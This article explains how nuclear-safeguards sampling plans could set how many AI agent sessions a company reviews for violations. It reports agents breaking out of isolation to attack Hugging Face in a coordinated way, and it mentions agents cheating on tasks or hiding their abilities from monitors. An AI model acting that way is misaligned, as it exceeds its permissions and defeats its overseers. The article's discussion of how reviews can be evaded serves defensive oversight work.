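# Sampling-based verification plans for large fleets of AI agents

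## What is a verification sampling plan, and why would a fleet of AI agents need one?

A verification sampling plan is a rule for checking part of a large collection of items for tampering. It sets how many items an inspector checks, how to pick them, and which results are grounds for alarm. The most developed plans come from nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Organizations that run thousands of AI agents now have a similar problem, because their agents produce more records than anyone can read closely and a few of those records may contain something serious.

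### The inspector's problem

A plant that makes nuclear fuel may hold thousands of containers, rods and assemblies, and its operator declares what each one contains. Inspectors cannot measure them all. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023, according to NEI Magazine, its inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field, or about eleven days per location.

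Factories also test samples of their products, but the defects they look for are accidental. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection from quality control because an inspector faces an adversary who acts strategically. If the inspector always checks the containers nearest the door, a dishonest operator will put the dummies at the back. If the inspector chooses containers at random, none is a safer hiding place than any other.

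*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, includes a worked example that introduces most of the vocabulary. In the example, a power reactor holds 100 assemblies of low-enriched uranium fuel, which contain 520 kg of uranium-235 in total. The 100 assemblies are the *population*, all the items the inspector wants to draw a conclusion about. The assemblies the inspector checks are the *sample*. Because the assemblies are much alike, they form a single *stratum*, a group of similar items that the inspector samples at one rate. A plant with several kinds of material would have several strata.

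The IAEA looks for the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive device, rather than the loss of every gram. For low-enriched uranium this is 75 kg of uranium-235. Each assembly holds 5.2 kg, so an operator would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to get that much (75 divided by 5.2 is 14.4, rounded up). The *detection probability* is the chance that the sample includes at least one of those 15. The IAEA aims for 50 percent with this kind of material, and for 90 percent with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are closer to use in a weapon.

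Geist concludes that the inspector should check five assemblies. The first assembly picked at random is genuine with probability 85/100, the next with probability 84/99, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives a 52 percent chance that four checks find only genuine assemblies, and a 44 percent chance that five do. Four checks therefore fall just short of the target, while five reach a detection probability of 56 percent. Five checks are enough only because the operator has to falsify 15 items and the inspector needs to find just one of them. If the operator had replaced only one assembly, five checks would have had a 5 percent chance of finding it.

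In this example, the inspector makes a yes-or-no check of whether each assembly contains nuclear material. This is *attribute sampling*. The IAEA (1982) scores a defective item as 1 and a sound item as 0 in its statistical manual. An operator who removed a little from every container would pass all such checks. To detect that kind of theft, the inspector needs *variables sampling*, which means measuring how much material each sampled item contains and comparing the result with the operator's figure. Inspectors use the two methods together. For a stratum of 200 items averaging 5 kg each, Geist shows the IAEA's software assigning six checks for items that are mostly or wholly empty, three for items with a substantial part missing, and one high-precision measurement for very small shortfalls.

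Measurement introduces another kind of error. Two honest measurements of one container will differ slightly, so the inspector has to decide how large a gap is too large. If the limit is low, some honest operators will exceed it by bad luck, and the chance of this is the *false alarm probability*, α. Raising the limit reduces α but lets more thefts pass unnoticed. The chance of missing a theft is β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that β generally tends towards one as α tends towards zero, so an inspector who refuses to risk any false alarm will detect almost nothing. In their models of attribute sampling, α is zero because nobody mistakes a sound item for a dummy. An alarm does not establish guilt, and the IAEA (2022) allows in its safeguards glossary that a discrepancy in the records may have an innocent cause.

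### From test bans to material accounts

The theory behind these plans grew out of arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the theory's development into three phases, beginning in 1961, 1968 and 1985.

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so they argued about how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States first wanted 10 to 20 inspections and came down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three (Science for Peace, 1984). They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left underground testing legal.

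In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) studied how much a few inspections could achieve against a state that chooses when to cheat. He modeled the problem as a two-player game in which the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as tremors or items coming off an assembly line. Avenhaus and Krieger call it probably the first genuine *inspection game* in the open literature, meaning a mathematical model in which the inspector and the inspected party each choose with the other's choice in mind.

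In the smallest possible case, there will be two tremors, the inspector can visit only one, and a cheating state must decide in advance which one will hide its secret test. If the inspector always visits the first, the state can safely test during the second, so the inspector's best course is to toss a coin. The state then faces a 50 percent risk of inspection whichever tremor it picks. A state that can wait and see has an advantage, because it can test safely during the second tremor if the inspector has already visited the first, and refrain if not. This makes an early visit worse for the inspector, who should then save the visit for the second tremor more often than not.

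The studies of those years contained little about measurement error. That changed with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programs, so inspectors had to check whole industries with imperfect instruments. Their main tool became material accountancy, which statisticians adapted from methods already in use in the chemical and nuclear industries. At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare the amount of material that should be present according to the books with the amount measured. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, and the statistical question is whether measurement error alone could explain it. In its 1972 model agreement, the IAEA also stated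 a purpose beyond detection: "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Most of the methods that could serve an agent fleet date from this period, because inspectors then had to account for large inventories, fallible measurements and a possible adversary in one calculation for the first time.

Agreements made after 1985 had a much wider reach, covering intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. In the same years, many people concluded that the non-proliferation system had failed in Iraq and North Korea, and theorists began to study how the technical and political sides of verification interact.

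The models have since spread to other fields. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance among the applications. It is less clear how many inspectors outside the nuclear field use them. In the open literature, Avenhaus and Krieger found no real application of the much-studied models for catching smugglers at sea, and they describe serious applications of game theory in general as still rare. Nuclear safeguards are the exception, and the case for borrowing from them rests on their long use of the models.

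### What an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's files. It works through a task in steps, reading the result of each before taking the next, sometimes for days. One agent's run on one task is a *session*. The record of a session, often called a transcript, typically contains the instructions, each action with its result, and the reasoning the model wrote down. The safeguards terms have natural counterparts for AI agents.

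| In a nuclear plant | In an agent fleet |
|---|---|
| The inventory | All sessions from the *fleet*, meaning all the agents that one organization runs, over some period |
| An item | A session |
| A falsified item, or defect | A *violation*: a session in which an agent did something without authorization |
| A measurement | A *review*: the examination of one session by a person or an AI model |
| A stratum of similar material | A group of similar sessions, such as all those with access to customer data |
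| One significant quantity | The *goal quantity*: the total harm that the plan should not miss |

A transcript holds far more information than the label on a fuel container, but someone has to read it. Developers measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and computer output takes longer to read than prose.

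A recent investigation gives an idea of the cost at scale. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model use.

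That is about $300 per transcript. The figure is crude because the money also paid for work on the messages and repeated passes over the same material, and everyday sessions are usually much shorter. At that rate, examining 10,000 sessions a week at this depth would cost about $3 million a week. METR's 1,300 transcripts also did not cover everything. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in or of the agents' shared message board.

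METR found that, despite the spending, its AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which the human investigators could only spot-check. Sampling plans for agents therefore need to include the *sensitivity* of a review, which is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a violation in a session that contains one. Geist's reactor example could leave this quantity out.

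Random sampling played a small part in the investigation. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, METR found that 9 had at some point taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. By the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, the share among all runs was probably between 15 and 49 percent. That range is wide, but it required only 30 runs, and hand-picked examples could not have provided it, however many there were.

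### How much to review, and when to raise an alarm

Anyone who runs a large fleet has to decide how many sessions to review, and of which kinds. One way, as in Geist's reactor example, is to choose the amount of harm that must not go unnoticed, work out how many violations would cause that much harm, and review enough sessions to have a good chance of finding at least one of those violations.

The other decision is when to raise an alarm. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave several AI models a set of agent transcripts in which human reviewers had already marked the misbehavior. When the alarm threshold was set to flag 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on their tasks and around 80 percent of the cases of agents hiding their abilities. Across 10,000 innocent sessions, a 5 percent rate means 500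 false alarms. If the fleet also produced ten real violations, the people handling the alarms would have to find ten cases among more than 500. Hall and Thompson conclude that such models are already very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

The decisions also compete for staff time, because hours spent on false alarms cannot go to further reviews. Safeguards statisticians have long worked on both problems together, and research on AI monitors is growing, but no published work appears to apply the full safeguards method to a fleet of agents. Most of the figures for such a fleet still have to be calculated, and adapting the formulas will need some care. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* mentions two assumptions behind the nuclear version, that a thief takes the same amount from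 each falsified item and that all items in a stratum have the same mass. Fuel assemblies come close to meeting the assumption about mass, but agent sessions do not, since one may correct a typing error and the next may rewrite a payment system.

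## What should be counted as an item, a violation and a serious amount of harm?

To calculate a sample size, an organization must first decide what counts as an item, what counts as a violation, and how much harm is serious. Nuclear inspectors can take most of these definitions from physics and decades of practice. An organization with a fleet of agents has to choose its own, and its choices can change the number of reviews it needs by a large factor.

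### Items, defects and significant quantities

The IAEA distinguishes items from bulk material. A fuel assembly or a drum is an item because inspectors can identify it individually and compare it with the operator's declaration. Powders, liquids and loose pellets are bulk material. A *defect* is a difference between the declared and measured amounts that is too large for measurement error to explain.

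Defects come in three sizes. In a *gross defect*, all or most of the material is missing. In a *partial defect*, the thief has left a fraction of it behind, and in a *bias defect*, only a small fraction is missing. The yes-or-no check in Geist's reactor example is meant to find gross defects. To find partial defects, inspectors need a measurement accurate to between 1 and 10 percent. To find bias defects, they have to analyze a small sample in a laboratory, which can reveal differences of less than 1 percent.

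A thief who takes less from each item is harder to catch at any one item, but has to tamper with more items to steal the same amount. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) includes a stratum of powder containers that hold an average of 0.375 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty 22 containers. Suppose the inspectors only tip each sampled container to feel whether its weight is about right, and notice a theft only when more than half the contents are gone. A thief could then take half from each container without being noticed, but would need 43 containers.

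The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, a third of the figure for the low-enriched uranium in Geist's reactor. The low-enriched figure is the highest of the three because that uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can make a weapon from it. Significant quantities differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for the material a weapon maker would lose in processing.

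### An action, a session or an agent

The choice of unit matters even in a nuclear fuel factory, where workers load pellets into rods and bundle the rods into assemblies. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) compares inspections at each of these stages. At 3 percent enrichment, 2,500 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Stealing that much would count as two defects if it came from two of the cylinders in which the raw material arrives, or as 863 defects if it came from finished rods.

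Reardon and colleagues assumed that inspectors could measure pellets with an error of about 0.1 percent, rods with 0.5 percent and assemblies with 1 percent. The smaller error is a reason to check pellets, but checking them doesn't show what happens to them afterwards. They concluded that small thefts after the rods were loaded would probably escape detection without extra measures such as surveillance. They saw practical advantages in combining checks at several stages.

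The records of AI agents nest in much the same way, with many sessions for each agent and many actions in each session. A single action, such as a command or payment, is quick to check, and software can compare it with a list of permissions. But a reviewer who checks actions one at a time doesn't see how they combine. An agent may have permission both to read a customer file and to post on an outside website, and only a reviewer who sees the two steps together can recognize a leak. For a similar reason, OpenAI designed a monitor for long-running sessions to follow the whole series of steps.

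A reviewer who examines everything an agent did in a week can see patterns across sessions, such as a series of payments each just below the amount that needs a manager's approval, but has to read far more. A single verdict on each agent also doesn't distinguish an agent with one violation from one with twenty. And an agent is less clearly defined than a fuel assembly. Its operator can copy it or restart it under another name, so even the list of agents may be incomplete.

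For most purposes, the session is the best compromise as the item to count. It has one set of instructions and one record, so a reviewer can compare the two. Some agents run for weeks without a natural stopping point, and their records have to be divided, perhaps by day, which splits some sequences of actions.

Sampling by session hides cooperation between agents. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's findings, reports that 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack. If each agent's run is one session, the attack counts as 700 violations by session but only one by incident. Sampling by session makes the attack easier to find, since any of the 700 transcripts could lead a reviewer to the rest, but it also makes the harm harder to judge. Someone who reads one transcript may see only an agent passing a hint to another, and even a serious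 break-in looks minor when its harm is divided across 700 sessions. Reviewers who find a suspicious session therefore need to be free to follow its links to others.

### When a session is a violation

In a session, the task instructions and the agent's permissions together come closest to an operator's declaration, so a reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with both.

A list of forbidden behaviors would be easier to apply, but it would have gaps. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when people use a model for real work, however thoroughly its developer has tested it. A reviewer who asks what the agent had authority to do can recognize misconduct that nobody anticipated. But the answer is unclear when the agent's instructions were vague. If a manager tells an agent to tidy up a database, two reviewers may well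 disagree about whether deleting old records was a violation.

Reviewers can record a violation without deciding what the agent intended. In its 1982 manual, the IAEA uses "defect" for both clerical mistakes and deliberate falsification, and leaves the explanation to the follow-up. Similarly, a reviewer can record that an agent sent out a customer list without permission, and investigators can later ask whether it misread its instructions. Failed attempts should probably count too, because an agent that is blocked once may succeed on a later attempt.

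The three sizes of defect have rough counterparts in agent sessions. An agent that abandons its task and uses the company's computers for something else resembles an empty container. An agent that finishes the task but takes one unauthorized step is more like a partial defect, and a reviewer has to read closely to notice it. An agent that slightly overstates how good its results are every time resembles a bias defect. In any one session this looks like ordinary error, so a reviewer would have to redo the work or compare many sessions to detect it.

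### Does harm have a quantity?

The most serious difficulty in borrowing from nuclear safeguards is that harm caused by software has no common unit of measurement, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a related objection to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, and tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Rost adds that someone who verifies capabilities must be as capable as the party under inspection, which a nuclear inspector need not be. AI developers use a mixture of methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, each with its own limits.

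Part of Rost's objection does not apply to a sampling plan for sessions, because it concerns what agents could do, while the plan concerns what they did. A payment or a deleted file usually leaves a trace that a reviewer can confirm. The point about the inspector's ability still applies, since a weak reviewer may fail to recognize a clever violation, which makes the review less sensitive.

A thief who takes 80 grams of plutonium from each of 100 containers ends up with 8 kg, as much as a thief who empties a few large ones. Harm from agents often does not add up in this way. If 100 agents each open one file without permission, the combined harm does not equal that of emptying a bank account. Management or a regulator must therefore judge whether 100 small violations should count as one large one. Management also has a reason to set the goal quantity high, because a higher goal means fewer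 reviews.

The best reply is that people make this judgment anyway. Safeguards statisticians also take the goal quantity as an input rather than deriving it from their formulas. The 1982 manual describes it as an amount "established by external considerations". To compare unlike materials, the IAEA uses an agreed unit, the *effective kilogram*, which no instrument measures directly. Plutonium counts at its actual weight, but the weight of uranium enriched to 1 percent or more is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 3 percent enrichment thus counts as 0.9 effective kilograms.

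AI companies already grade harm less formally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns severity levels to what it finds. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test its monitor for long-running sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company reported that those they missed were all of low severity. How reassuring that is depends on what OpenAI counts as low. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out the kinds of incident the company will disclose. A company that has no such policy and reviews 1 percent of its sessions has still accepted that some harm will go unnoticed, whether or not anyone has worked out how much.

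Writing down the goal quantity is useful because a regulator or a customer can then dispute it, but a published goal can be as wrong as a private one. An organization can limit the harm from a wrong goal by calculating its plan for several goal quantities and checking how much the result changes. It can also set separate goals for harms that it cannot sensibly compare, much as the IAEA has separate significant quantities for plutonium and uranium.

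### An invented fleet

Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents, which complete 100,000 sessions a week, or 20 per agent. The company sorts the agents into strata by their permissions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) supports this approach, as it links greater access and higher-stakes tasks to greater potential harm if an agent exceeds its instructions. The company sets its goal quantity at 100 harm units a week.

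| Stratum | Agents | Sessions a week | Harm units per violation | Violations needed to reach 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read-only access | 3,500 | 70,000 | 1 | 100 |
| B: can change code or documents | 1,300 | 26,000 | 10 | 10 |
| C: can move money or holds administrator rights | 200 | 4,000 | 100 | 1 |

Violations in different strata can also reach the goal together, for example 50 in A and five in B.

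The inspector's task is much harder in this fleet than in Geist's reactor, where an operator had to replace 15 of 100 assemblies. Here, serious harm can result if one session in 700 is a violation in stratum A, one in 2,600 in B, or one in 4,000 in C. If every session in a week were a violation, the harm would total 730,000 units. The goal quantity is about 0.014 percent of that total, whereas the reactor's goal quantity of 75 kg was 14 percent of the uranium-235 on site. Stratum C has only 4 percent of the sessions but more than half of the 730,000 units.

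The weights of 1, 10 and 100 are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A real company could start from the cost of past incidents or from the limits it places on its agents. If an agent can pay out no more than $10,000 in a session, that limit caps the loss, just as the contents of a container cap what a thief can take. But limits can fail, as they did when agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face. A read-only agent could also do far more than one unit of harm if it read a password and passed it to an agent in stratum C. A cautious company would therefore base its weights on something close to the worst plausible violation in each stratum rather than the average one.

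Changing the assumptions changes the number of violations that the plan has to look for:

| Assumption changed | Violations in A | Violations in B | Violations in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Goal quantity of 200 units | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 units per violation in B | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 units per violation in C | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 1,000 units per violation in C | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All weights and the goal multiplied by ten | 100 | 10 | 1 |

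The last row shows that the harm unit can be arbitrary, because only the ratio between the goal and the weights matters. The row above it shows a limit of the method. Once a single violation reaches the goal, a higher weight makes no difference, because there can't be less than one violation to find. A company that regards a violation in stratum C as a catastrophe therefore has to demand a higher detection probability or give fewer agents such powers.

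Lowering the weight in C from 100 to 25 has a much larger effect, because the reviewers then need to find any one of four violations instead of the only one. The choice of a week as the period also matters, because a fleet that caused 20 units of harm every week would cause 1,040 in a year without reaching the goal's threshold in any week.

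## How many sessions must be reviewed to find a violation?

In the invented fleet, a week's violations reach the goal quantity of 100 harm units if there are 100 in stratum A, ten in B or one in C. The company wants, say, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of sessions it must review depends far more on the number of violations than on the total number of sessions. The calculation is simplest if reviewers recognize every violation they read, but that assumption will have to be dropped later.

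### The chance of missing them all

Suppose a stratum contains N sessions, d of which are violations, and reviewers pick n sessions at random. The first violation escapes if it is among the N − n sessions that nobody reads, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − n − 1 unread places remain among the other N − 1 sessions, so the second violation escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance β of missing all d violations is the product of these fractions:

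β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. For Geist's reactor, with 100 assemblies, 15 dummies and five checks, it gives the same 44 percent chance of missing every dummy as before.

The exact formula is awkward because nobody can rearrange it neatly to give n. The IAEA manual therefore uses an approximation. Every fraction in the product is slightly smaller than the first one, so putting the first in place of all the others slightly overstates the chance of a miss. The product becomes (1 − n/N)^d, and solving for n gives

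n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up.

For the reactor this comes to 4.5, which rounds up to the same five checks. The approximation overstates the chance of a miss, so it can give a few more checks than needed but never fewer.

The number of violations has a dramatic effect on the sample size. For a stratum of 10,000 sessions, the approximation gives these figures:

| Violations among 10,000 sessions | Reviews for a 50% chance of finding one | Reviews for a 95% chance |
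|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 2,929 | 7,764 |
| 5 | 1,295 | 4,508 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 70 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 30 |

If there is only one violation, the chance of finding it equals the share of sessions reviewed, so a 95 percent chance requires reviewing 95 percent of them. No sampling method can improve on this unless something distinguishes the bad session in advance. With ten violations, reviewing 26 percent of sessions gives the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Each violation has a 74 percent chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all ten is only 5 percent.

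### Goals set as a percentage

Many sampling rules require a few dozen checks however large the population is, because they set the goal as a percentage of bad items instead of a number. At a fixed percentage, a larger population contains proportionally more bad items, so the sample does not need to grow. For its nuclear inventories, Los Alamos National Laboratory follows federal rules that require 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3, 5 or 10 percent of items are bad, depending on how sensitive the material is. Wendelberger calculated in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* that these rules require 99, 59 and 29 checks, whether the population is 15,000 items or ten million.

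If a company applied the 5 percent rule to stratum A and found no violations in 59 of the 70,000 sessions, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent were violations. But 5 percent of 70,000 is 3,500 violations, which would do 35 times the goal quantity of harm. If stratum C contained only one violation, 59 reviews would have a 1.5 percent chance of finding it.

Percentage goals do suit problems that are widespread if they exist at all. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that researchers at AI companies no longer understand the code and experiments that AI produces for them. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, who have to explain the work without help from AI. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on it. The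 main danger they have in mind is a general loss of understanding, so they calculate how many audits would reveal at least one failure if a given share of all the work would fail:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

All nine figures are correct for a very large body of work. If a quarter of it would fail, each audit has a 75 percent chance of finding nothing, and the probability that 16 audits all find nothing is 0.75^16, or 1.002 percent. That is just over the 1 percent limit, so a 17th audit is needed. The number changes slightly for a smaller body of work. If a company produced 200 pieces of research in three months and 50 would fail, the exact hypergeometric formula would require 16 audits and the IAEA approximation 18. The approximation is most accurate when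 there are few bad items, and here there are more bad items than audits.

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest burden, but the number rises quickly as failures become rarer. If 1 percent of the work would fail, a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure would take 459 audits. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates auditors will have to use warning signs as well as random selection. Their figures assume that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. In the invented fleet, the company is looking for violations that occur in at most one session in 700, so it has to review thousands of sessions.

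### One rule for several strata

A company with several strata has to allow for violations in more than one of them. Let x be the harm from one violation in a stratum and M the goal quantity. It takes M/x violations to reach the goal in that stratum alone, and putting this number in place of d gives the IAEA's rule:

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

The rule gives each stratum enough reviews to detect the whole goal quantity there. The IAEA manual shows that this leaves no gap even if violations are split between strata, with half the harm in each of two, although each half would be easier to miss.

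Under the rule, the share of sessions that nobody reads in a stratum is β^(x/M), which is also the chance that any one violation there escapes. If the stratum contains d violations, they all escape with probability β^(dx/M), where dx is their combined harm. Multiplying these probabilities across strata adds the exponents, so the chance that every violation escapes is β raised to the power of total harm divided by M. If the total harm equals M, this chance is β, however the violations are distributed across strata.

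For example, 50 violations in A and five in B would do 50 units of harm in each stratum. At a detection probability of 95 percent, reviewers would have a 22.4 percent chance of missing all the violations in A and the same chance of missing all those in B, which makes a 5 percent chance of missing both. Someone planning sabotage would therefore gain nothing by preferring one stratum to another. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, considers it valuable that the detection probability depends only on the total, and keeps this property in an improved version of the method that needs fewer measurements.

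The same formula gives the chance of detection when the harm is above or below the goal. With the plan set at 95 percent, reviewers would have a 26 percent chance of finding a violation if violations did 10 units of harm, a 78 percent chance if they did 50, and a 99.75 percent chance if they did 200.

The IAEA manual tests the rule on a uranium fuel plant with 67,730 items in seven strata and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. The plan requires 994 checks. In one scenario, a thief takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the rest from three others. Inspectors have at least a 30 percent chance of missing the theft in any single stratum, but only a 4.4 percent chance of missing it in all of them. In two other scenarios, the overall chance of a miss is 4.9 and 4.3 percent. The results are a little below 5 percent because the plan rounds every sample size up.

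Planners can lose this protection by rounding the goal before they calculate the sample size. Suppose each violation in stratum B did 40 units of harm, so that the goal was 2.5 violations. A planner who rounded this up to three would choose too small a sample for B. Two violations in B and 20 in A would then do 100 units of harm and go undetected with probability 7.5 percent instead of 5. Using x/M without rounding avoids the problem.

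*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a similar gap. At an imaginary enrichment plant, each cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60 kg of uranium-235, and the goal quantity is 75 kg. A thief who takes all 75 kg from this stratum has to tamper with two cylinders. The thief does best by taking almost everything in one cylinder, which provides 80 percent of the goal, and the rest from depleted uranium. The chance of detection is then 11.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for the best theft from a single stratum. In a plutonium example with four strata, splitting the theft lowers the chance from 90.8 to 84.6 percent. The inspectors use several instruments, some of which miss small thefts, so the simple proof no longer applies and a computer has to search for the combination of thefts that is hardest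 to detect.

### The weekly workload

The rule gives the following sample sizes for the invented fleet, which completes 70,000 sessions a week in stratum A, 26,000 in B and 4,000 in C:

| Detection probability | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Reviews in C | Total | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 157 | 574 | 800 | 1,531 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 484 | 1,742 | 2,000 | 4,226 | 4.2% |
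| 90% | 1,594 | 5,348 | 3,600 | 10,542 | 10.5% |
| 95% | 2,066 | 6,731 | 3,800 | 12,597 | 12.6% |
| 99% | 3,151 | 9,596 | 3,960 | 16,707 | 16.7% |

The IAEA uses three of these levels. Besides the 90 and 50 percent already mentioned, Geist lists 20 percent for checking the seals on less sensitive material.

For a 95 percent chance of detecting a week with exactly 100 units of harm, reviewers read about 3 percent of the sessions in A, 26 percent in B and 95 percent in C. If each review took 20 minutes, this would require 105 people working 40 hours a week. A company that accepted a 50 percent chance of missing such a week would need a third as many reviews.

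The fuel plant needed checks on only 1.5 percent of its items for the same 95 percent chance of detection. Its largest items held 20 kg each, so a thief had to falsify at least 75 of them to reach the goal, whereas in stratum C a single violation is enough. The number of reviews therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about harm. If a violation in C did 25 units of harm instead of 100, the stratum would need 2,109 reviews instead of 3,800. If the company doubled its goal quantity to 200 units, the total for the whole fleet would fall from 12,597 to about 7,760. The time each review takes does not affect these numbers. Even if sessions in C took ten times as long to read, the company could not move reviews to a stratum with shorter sessions without leaving C less protected than the plan requires.

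The manual also derives a second formula from game theory, n = −N(x/M) ln β, and treats it as equivalent in practice to the main rule. The two nearly agree for the fuel plant's first stratum, where the second formula gives 479 checks and the main rule gives 470. But for stratum C, the second formula gives 11,983 reviews, although the stratum has only 4,000 sessions. The second formula works only when one item holds a small part of the goal quantity. A company whose most powerful agents could do serious harm in one session should use the main rule.

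### When reviewers miss things

So far, reviewers have recognized every violation they read. Bevill and colleagues divide detection into two steps, selecting a defective item and then identifying it as defective. For agent sessions, the chance of the second step is the sensitivity of the review, s. A violation is now discovered only if someone picks the session, with probability n/N, and also recognizes the problem, with probability s. In the formulas, s·n/N therefore takes the place of n/N, and the required sample becomes

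n = (N/s)(1 − β^(x/M))

This calculation assumes a sensitivity of 0.8, close to what the strongest models achieved in Hall and Thompson's test on agents that were hiding their abilities. It holds that value fixed, although sensitivity depends on where the company sets its alarm threshold. The number of reviews needed rises from 2,066 to 2,583 in stratum A and from 6,731 to 8,414 in B. In C it rises from 3,800 to 4,750, which is more than the stratum's 4,000 sessions. Even if reviewers read every session in C once, they would have only an 80 percent chance of finding a lone violation.

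In A and B, the company can make up for mediocre reviewers by reading more sessions. If reviewers in A recognized only half of all violations, they would have to read twice as many sessions. In C, the company has no more sessions to read, so it has to improve the reviews or read some sessions again.

A second reader can help a great deal if the two readers' mistakes are unrelated. If each misses 20 percent of violations, together they would miss only 4 percent. To reach 95 percent in C, the company could have one reader go through all 4,000 sessions and another reread 3,750 of them, for a total of 7,750 readings. That is about twice the number a perfect reader would need. Including A and B, the weekly total would be 18,747 readings.

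In strata A and B, reading a new session is a better use of time than rereading an old one. A first reading has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a violation if one is there. Rereading a session that the first reader passed adds only 16 percentage points, because the second reader can help only with the 20 percent of violations that the first one missed. As long as a stratum has unread sessions, a reader is therefore five times as likely to find a violation by reading one of them.

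A second reader also helps less if both readers have the same blind spot. Suppose each catches 80 percent of violations alone, neither can recognize a kind that makes up 10 percent of the total, and their other mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 89 percent instead of 96, and adding more readers with the same blind spot could never raise this above 90. If all their mistakes coincide, the second reader adds nothing. Two copies of one AI model with the same instructions are likely to share more mistakes than a model and a person would. A company can check for shared mistakes by giving both readers the same sessions with known violations. If each reader misses 20 percent of the violations and much more than 4 percent are missed by both, their mistakes are related.

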